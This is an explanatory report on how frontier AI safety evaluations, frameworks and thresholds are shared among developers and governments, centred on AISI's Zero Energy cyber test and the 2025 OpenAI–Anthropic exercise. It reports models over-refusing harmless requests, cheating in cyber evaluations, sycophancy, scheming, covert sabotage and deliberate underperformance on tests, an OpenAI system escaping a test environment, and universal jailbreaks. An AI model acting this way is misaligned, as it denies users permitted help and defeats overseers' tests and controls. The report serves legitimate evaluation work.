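# Sharing and adopting safety evaluation standards for frontier AI across developers and countries

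## Frontier model safety tests and the bodies that run them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers, the companies that train these models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. They also test whether the protections around the models hold. These structured tests are called safety evaluations. Government institutes and private organisations also run them, often on the same models.

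Few organizations in this field develop all their safety tests and rules themselves. A developer may test its model with government-written software, include a government's findings in its own release documents, or copy a competitor's rule about when a model needs stronger protection. Much of this borrowing involves evaluation standards, which are agreed rules for what to test, how to run and score the test, or what result requires action. How far an organization can rely on someone else's work depends on what it has borrowed and how much of that it can check.

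### What goes into a test

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of Zero Energy, a cyber test in which it had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network.

An evaluation starts from a threat, a way a model could lead to harm. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the threat was an AI system that works its way through a well-defended corporate network without human help. The abstract describes a network with no intentionally planted route to compromise, so a model had to find one itself. An earlier AISI exercise, The Last Ones, contained a built-in weakness.

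Next, the testers turn the threat into tasks. Zero Energy has one, set in the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separately administered groups of Windows machines (corporate, management and research), with endpoint protection and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The model must recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research group's chief administrator account. An intruder can reuse this hash to take control. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

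Test scores depend as much on the version of the model as on the task. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards off, so the scores do not describe the products the public uses. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

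A tester also has to choose the prompts and tools. Each model had a virtual machine running Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security-testing software, and a connection to the simulated network, but no login credentials or internet access. AISI stated the objective and gave no hints. The tester must also decide how long a model may keep trying, usually by capping the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it reads and writes. This cap can determine the result. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on earlier simulated networks, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes another set of cyber tests in which AISI applied a cap of 2.5 million. Under that cap, the Astra models would probably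 have scored nothing on Zero Energy.

A run succeeded only if the model produced the correct hash. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short), with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

Interpreting these scores takes more judgment than any other part of the evaluation. AISI called them a lower bound on the models' abilities, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could all raise them. But the scores may also overstate how well the models would do against real networks, because no security staff watched the test network, a standard Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. Peter Haigh of the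 NCSC considered the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He still advised British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and audits

Zero Energy is a capability test. Such tests look for the most a model can do, so testers prefer to run them before the developer adds protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers, recommends in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that testers use every available means, including further training of the model, within the limits of a specific threat.

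In a safeguard test, the tester attacks a model with its protections on and records how much effort it takes to get past them. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government release of December 2025, says that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. A model's capability does not determine how strong its safeguards are, so capability tests and safeguard tests cannot replace each other.

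Some capabilities can only be tested with human subjects. In an uplift study, one group attempts a risky task with the model's help, and a control group attempts it without the model, for example with only a web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps. In biology, the task might be a set of steps from a protocol for synthesising a pathogen.

An audit examines the developer and its practices, which may include whether the company ran the tests it promised, interpreted the results fairly and acted on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes independent evaluations of the company's models from "methodology reviews", in which outsiders assess how the company itself evaluates and interprets risk. A developer can pass an audit and still have a dangerous model if the policy it follows requires too little.

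### Methods, results and decision rules

Three different things can pass from one body to another: a method, a result or a decision rule.

A method is the means of testing, such as the questions, the simulated network, the software or the scoring guide. In April 2024 AISI made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, available to anyone. A method can also be shared under restrictions. The US government's institute and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale withheld the data so that models could not learn the test in advance.

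A result is what a tester finds by applying a method to a particular model. Developers reuse results when they publish an institute's findings in a system card, the document that reports a new model's tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found.

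Most developers of frontier models set out their decision rules in a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. These rules usually take the form of capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Another company could copy that threshold without seeing an OpenAI test, but it would have to agree with OpenAI about how much risk is acceptable, a judgement that no measurement can supply.

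Relying on another body's test result takes more trust than using its method, as an error in Zero Energy shows. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in AISI's words, the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise". AISI's own review had missed the fault.

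If a second institute had borrowed the simulated network, its engineers would have had the router's settings and the logs of their own runs. They might have missed the fault and reproduced it, but they could also have found it, fixed it and run the models again. An institute that borrowed only the result, 12 successes in 12 runs, could not have done this, because the head start can't be detected from the result alone. It would have had to rely on AISI to notice the error and admit it, which AISI did.

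Anyone who relies on another tester's figure also has to trust that the tester had the right version of the model, gave it enough tokens and read the transcripts for cheating. The last check matters because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A result is hard to interpret without knowing the method. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set and none of the "Elite" ones. Someone who saw only those scores and AISI's 11 out of 11 might think the two testers disagreed, but they had given the model different tasks.

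### Reliance, mutual recognition and harmonisation

Reliance means using another body's test result as evidence while still making one's own decision. If Japan's institute studied the Zero Energy report, weighed its flaws and advised the Japanese government as it saw fit, it would be relying on AISI. Under mutual recognition, each side agrees to accept the other's tests or approvals as sufficient. If Japan and Britain had such an agreement, neither would repeat the other's tests.

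Harmonisation means replacing different standards with one common standard. It differs from mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results, and either can exist without the other. Two countries could adopt the same cyber test but each insist on running it domestically. They could also keep different tests and accept each other's results.

Institutes can cooperate without recognizing each other's findings. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, but this does not oblige either to treat the other's findings as final. Recognition also works best where a test can support something like a certificate, and in October 2024 AISI thought the science was too new for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

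*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would cut companies' costs across borders even if some countries made them compulsory and others left them voluntary. Governments would then need to agree only on the method and could keep their own decision rules.

### Who does the testing

Developers have their models first and control everyone else's access before release. They also publish a good deal about their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and safeguards.

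AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the better funded of the two government institutes that appear most often in this field. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It does not approve or ban models, and developers give it access voluntarily.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and says that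 in November it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. NIST still releases testing methods, and later that month it asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Other countries can therefore adopt American testing methods more easily than they can use American findings.

The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, differs from both because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself.

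The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and has run joint tests. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agreed that testers should state their objective in advance, check their results for errors and report enough for others to repeat the work. The members had not settled how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, or how flexible a common report template should be.

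Outside evaluators are organisations other than developers and governments that test models or audit safety practices. METR, a nonprofit research group, is among the best known and measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME. Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes one expert who attributes short testing windows and limited access to the evaluators' need to stay on the companies' "good side".

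### From Bletchley to late 2026

- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, now AISI. The US founded its own institute the same year.
- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They undertook to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they could reduce them.
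- November 2024: The Network formed, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK and US institutes published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later one of OpenAI's o1.
- 2025: "Safety" went out of the names. The UK institute put "Security" in its place. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with much the same work, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. The Network took its present name late in the year.
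- May 2026: CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models. The same month, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
- September 2026: The heads of several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. It calls for internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and independent board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI that autumn.
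- December 2026: AISI published the Zero Energy results. It had expected no public model to complete the test that year, and it now plans to try models from other companies.

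## How developers copy one another's safety methods

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and that September Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI also restricted development and deployment by level of risk, and it set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee its safety measures, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules. Google DeepMind became the third company with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

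At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

The companies acknowledge some of the borrowing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets new legal requirements, credits METR's original proposal. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's website (2026) includes a review of its first year under the policy, in which the company wrote that it had aimed to offer an example for others to draw on. METR (2025) also hosts a framework text written as if by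 a developer, apparently for companies to adapt.

In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is significantly better than its own and that it could add the protection at similar or lower cost. The company won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### What the twelve frameworks share

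All twelve frameworks that METR compared contain safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Capability thresholds, evaluation schedules and conditions for halting deployment each appear in nine, and conditions for halting development appear in eight. Only seven commit the company to testing hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a dangerous model can score below any threshold if the test is weak.

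Most of the frameworks concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, however, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores, while most others describe dangerous abilities in words.

Developers also test on different schedules. Anthropic at first ran a full round of tests at least every three months, then extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later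 version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

Conditions for halting have changed most since METR's count. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it may still pause whenever it chooses. OpenAI still requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level, and it had to act on that rule in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on its Astra model on 7 August, after tests suggested the model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. The work was to resume once it met stricter security controls.

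### Biological misuse in three frameworks

Comparing the three oldest frameworks on a single risk shows how much they can differ within a shared outline. Anthropic's current text is version 3.4. Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, which was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

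| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "High": meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
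| Second threshold | Higher: the model can replace the scarce experts whom a team would need for a novel weapon | Higher ("Critical"): an expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model could make a threat without human intervention | Lower ("tracked"): the same actors could cause significant but not severe harm |
| Baseline for comparison | None stated for the main threshold; the best AI models of 2023 for the second | Tools available in 2021, for the main threshold | No generative AI |
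| Test | No fixed list; the company argues its case from evaluations and other evidence | No details in the framework | "Early warning evaluations" built on specific threat scenarios |
| Trigger | The company's judgement that a model has crossed the threshold | The company's judgement, sometimes as a precaution | An alert threshold, set below the main one, starts a response plan |
| Safeguards | Filters on harmful requests and answers, vetted access for exempt users, attack testing, bug bounties, security controls | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before external release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Misuse safeguards before external release, with a written safety case at the main threshold; "Security Level 2+" recommended |

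The three main thresholds are worded similarly, and all of them concern people who could not make such a weapon unaided. But they can give different results because their baselines differ. In a hypothetical trial, groups with a new model complete 60% of a laboratory protocol, groups with the best AI of 2023 complete 50%, and groups with no AI complete 30%. The new model adds 30 percentage points over Google DeepMind's baseline, which is no AI, and 10 over the baseline in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which is the best AI of 2023. The companies could therefore accept the same data and still disagree about how much the model helps. They also have different kinds of attacker in mind, which could add to the disagreement.

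The companies' second thresholds differ, so a company that wanted to copy the industry's biological threshold would have to choose one developer's version. Anthropic and OpenAI each added a higher level for novel weapons. Anthropic's level describes a model that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and it concerns weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind has a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and in April 2026 it added an earlier warning level below that.

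Developers have converged more in practice than in their written policies on when to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines its High level by what a model can do, but *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for an earlier product, records that the company applied the High safeguards without definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. Anthropic had adopted a similar written rule in October 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI used the same reasoning about Astra's cyber capabilities in 2026. The companies may have copied this rule from each other, or they may have adopted it separately once their tests could no longer clearly rule out dangerous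 capabilities.

The safeguards also overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all vet users who want access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to its biological protections regardless of what competitors do. Security is less uniform. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level to protect against insiders as well as non-state attackers. Anthropic had moved the other way in May 2025, removing sophisticated insiders from the security standard tied to its biological threshold. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people with an unguarded model, who were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Both companies can truthfully report that they secure their weights against biological misuse, even though their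 standards differ.

### Briefs, system cards and shared software

Frameworks contain few of the details that a testing team needs. Companies get those details from one another in other ways, some of which are more like publishing than making an agreement.

One way developers copy one another's safety methods is through the Frontier Model Forum. Experts at its member companies contribute what they have learned, the Forum turns it into a public brief with common terms, and developers draw on the brief when they write their own procedures. For example, the Forum's taxonomy of evaluations recommends repeating safeguard tests after a model is trained further, its protections change or it gains a new tool, though members don't have to follow this recommendation.

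In November 2026 the Forum proposed something closer to a common measuring scale. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes, grades a method of getting round a model's cyber safeguards from zero to three on each of four points:

- how much the attacker gains over what is already available
- how many kinds of attack the method opens up
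- how easily someone could use it
- how easily someone could find it

Capability gain counts most. A jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline scores zero for capability gain if black-market services already do that equally well. The combined rating runs from low to critical, modeled on a scale that security teams already use for software flaws. If companies adopt the draft, an engineer at one could understand another's "critical" rating without learning its private scale. Ratings from different years will be harder to compare, because the baseline changes as models and other tools improve. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

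Developers can learn safety methods from one another's system cards. The weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, assessments against two levels, outside testing, and a check on whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly. A competitor can compare that list with its own and see what it has left out. Repeating the tests is harder. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, went through the 217-page report and complained that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant.

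Public benchmarks are easier to reuse because they come with fixed questions and fixed marking. A developer can download the set, run its model and compare its score with other companies' scores. Anthropic used LAB-Bench, an open set of biology research tasks, when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, develops benchmarks for the industry in several fields, including virology. Each company still has to judge what its score means, because no number of correct answers is enough by itself to establish that a model gives "meaningful help" to a novice.

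Developers can share more of a test's procedure through Inspect, the UK institute's software. A test written in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model should work through them, and a scorer. The user chooses a model, runs the test and gets a log of what the model did. Another team can run the same code on a different model or replace only the solver with a better one. This removes many accidental differences between testers, such as one using a stricter marking script. Testers may still use different token limits or versions of the model, which mattered so much in Zero Energy.

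A reporting template standardises what a developer discloses after a test. Developers following STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, report which threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how well the model and any human comparison group did, and how the developer interpreted the result. Companies can still use different questions, but a reader of two completed templates could at least see whether one company had compared its model with novices and the other with experts, which percentage scores alone would not show.

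### Ratings of the frameworks

METR recorded which elements each framework contained. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, assessed how much the same twelve companies had committed to do. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

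Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also estimated how much the companies have yet to copy from one another. They combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework. This framework, made up entirely of practices that developers had already adopted, scored 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median |
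|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

Governance has the widest gap, even though appointing a risk officer takes no new science and banks already have the role. The median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. METR had found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, so frameworks that cover the same topic can still differ greatly in substance. Even the combined framework scores poorly on risk analysis, where the methods may not exist yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

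These percentages need some caution because SaferAI scored the frameworks against a model its own researchers had helped to develop, and a rater with other priorities would weight the criteria differently. The study also measured written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Anthropic's 34% predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. The gap between the median and the combined framework is more reliable than any single score, since the same raters and criteria produced both figures.

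For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues published a score, their reasoning and supporting quotations, so a reader who doubts a score can check the passage behind it. Checking the companies themselves is usually harder. The study found many commitments too vague for an observer to tell whether a company had kept them, including some that used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development. Replicating an actual test is harder still, because Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance and OpenAI's framework leaves out the details of its capability evaluations, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes.

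### Similar wording and actual practice

An outside tester could not check some thresholds even with full access to the model. All three leading companies have such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and each defines it in terms of its own work. Google DeepMind's upper level is a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all of its own research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress. OpenAI's "High" level is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind plans to use information about its own research progress as well as tests, which is sensible, but nobody outside Google has that information. Anthropic has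 revised its definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

Companies also depart from their own written commitments. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, which hardly matters, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out could matter a good deal because it can make a model look weaker than it is, although Anthropic judged the risk to be low. The public knows about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. If another company promised the same tests but published no such review, readers could not tell from its framework whether it had made similar lapses.

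Similar wording in companies' safety policies is weak evidence that their practices are similar, or that they would reach the same verdict on the same model. It does show that the companies have agreed on which dangers to look for, and it gives employees and critics commitments to hold them to.

Safety cases, the newest idea to spread, may make comparison harder still. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Anthropic drew on the method when it revised its policy in 2024, and Google DeepMind uses safety cases for models that reach its critical levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company hopes this will eventually meet the standard of a safety case. A safety case can include evidence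 that a fixed checklist would miss, but two companies can use the same format with reasoning of very different quality. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

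## Testing by rivals, hired evaluators and a planned industry body

Third parties can judge a developer's safety arguments only if someone chooses them, gives them access and pays them. A company can hire its own evaluators, but the leading developers have also looked for testers they could share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In 2026, both made deals for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and they began planning an industry standards body with Google.

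### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. An alignment test checks how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its user or helps with an obvious crime. Each company tested through the other's public API, the interface for software developers, and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not interrupt the tests. The results therefore apply to the models alone, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have further protections.

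Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, in which a version of Claude played the user and invented difficult situations. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

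Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model. On most tests, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with drug recipes, spyware and attack planning more readily than the Claude models did. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them, and in the worst cases encouraging their delusions. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

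OpenAI ran a different set of tests on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both kept a secret password perfectly, as o3 did, according to OpenAI (2025). On questions of fact, with web browsing switched off, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but made more things up. The exercise had no common rule for how bad a false answer is compared with no answer, so it doesn't settle whether this result counts for or against Claude. OpenAI also ran the models 100 times through each of 13 simulated jobs that tempted them to lie or cheat. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

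Neither company wanted readers to treat these numbers as a ranking, with good reason. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, so OpenAI's models had to call tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of conversations. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often in a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

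OpenAI's tests had a different bias. Some of the prompts came from people who had searched for weak spots in OpenAI's models, so a Claude model could do well because nobody had searched for weak spots in Claude. In a jailbreak test of 60 questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, an automatic grader also wrongly marked some careful refusals as failures, more often for Claude. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that bad grading explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

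A competitor can bring tests that a company's own staff had not considered. OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing, for example. But a competitor is badly placed to judge whose model is safer, because it knows one family of models much better than the other. The exercise came too late to affect any release, because all the models were already on the market. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the two reports came out on 27 August. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing test materials openly would be easier to extend to other developers.

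### The 2026 agreement

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to agree on a contract for testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, dates the talks between the companies and their lawyers to earlier in the year. The agreement would have been legally binding, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to retain the other's data. The deal would not have covered unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

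The contract would thus have kept the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, testing only after release. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. API access to products already on sale would probably not have given Anthropic any warning of that. Depending on the contract's definition of "data", the promise not to keep data might also have left outsiders with no transcripts to check the conclusions against.

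The evidence that the deal lapsed is thin. It comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relays a podcast's summary that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Mint described the talks as ongoing, and AzerNEWS reported that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents.

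Ehsan argues that any such deal would be fragile, though the reasons are Ehsan's own and don't come from anyone in the talks. A rival would learn where a model fails. It could also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. And a competitor's written warning would be damaging evidence in court if the company released the model anyway. Elon Musk said of a similar idea that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

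Distillation fits the reported terms best, since a promise not to keep data is an obvious protection against it. But any paying customer can already send questions to a commercial model, so the deal would have added little to that risk unless the companies again relaxed their filters. The liability argument would apply to any outside evaluator, since a warning from one would create the same paper trail, yet both companies have since signed up evaluators who can publish what they find.

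### What an embedded evaluator can see

Those evaluators follow from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked every frontier company to give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised something similar.

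Ordinary outside evaluators often see a model only briefly and through an API. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and question staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator with an employee's access could also look at the company's internal figures, which could make the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research checkable for the first time.

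In October, METR moved six people into Anthropic under an "employee-like" arrangement, with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it can share details after an internal review if the need is great enough. METR must also keep the team's work separate, even from its own researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

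Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and METR has the best terms:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public | None named |
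| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators receive whatever each assessment needs, which may include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each evaluator's role. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. OpenAI linked these deals to its commitments under the White House accord.

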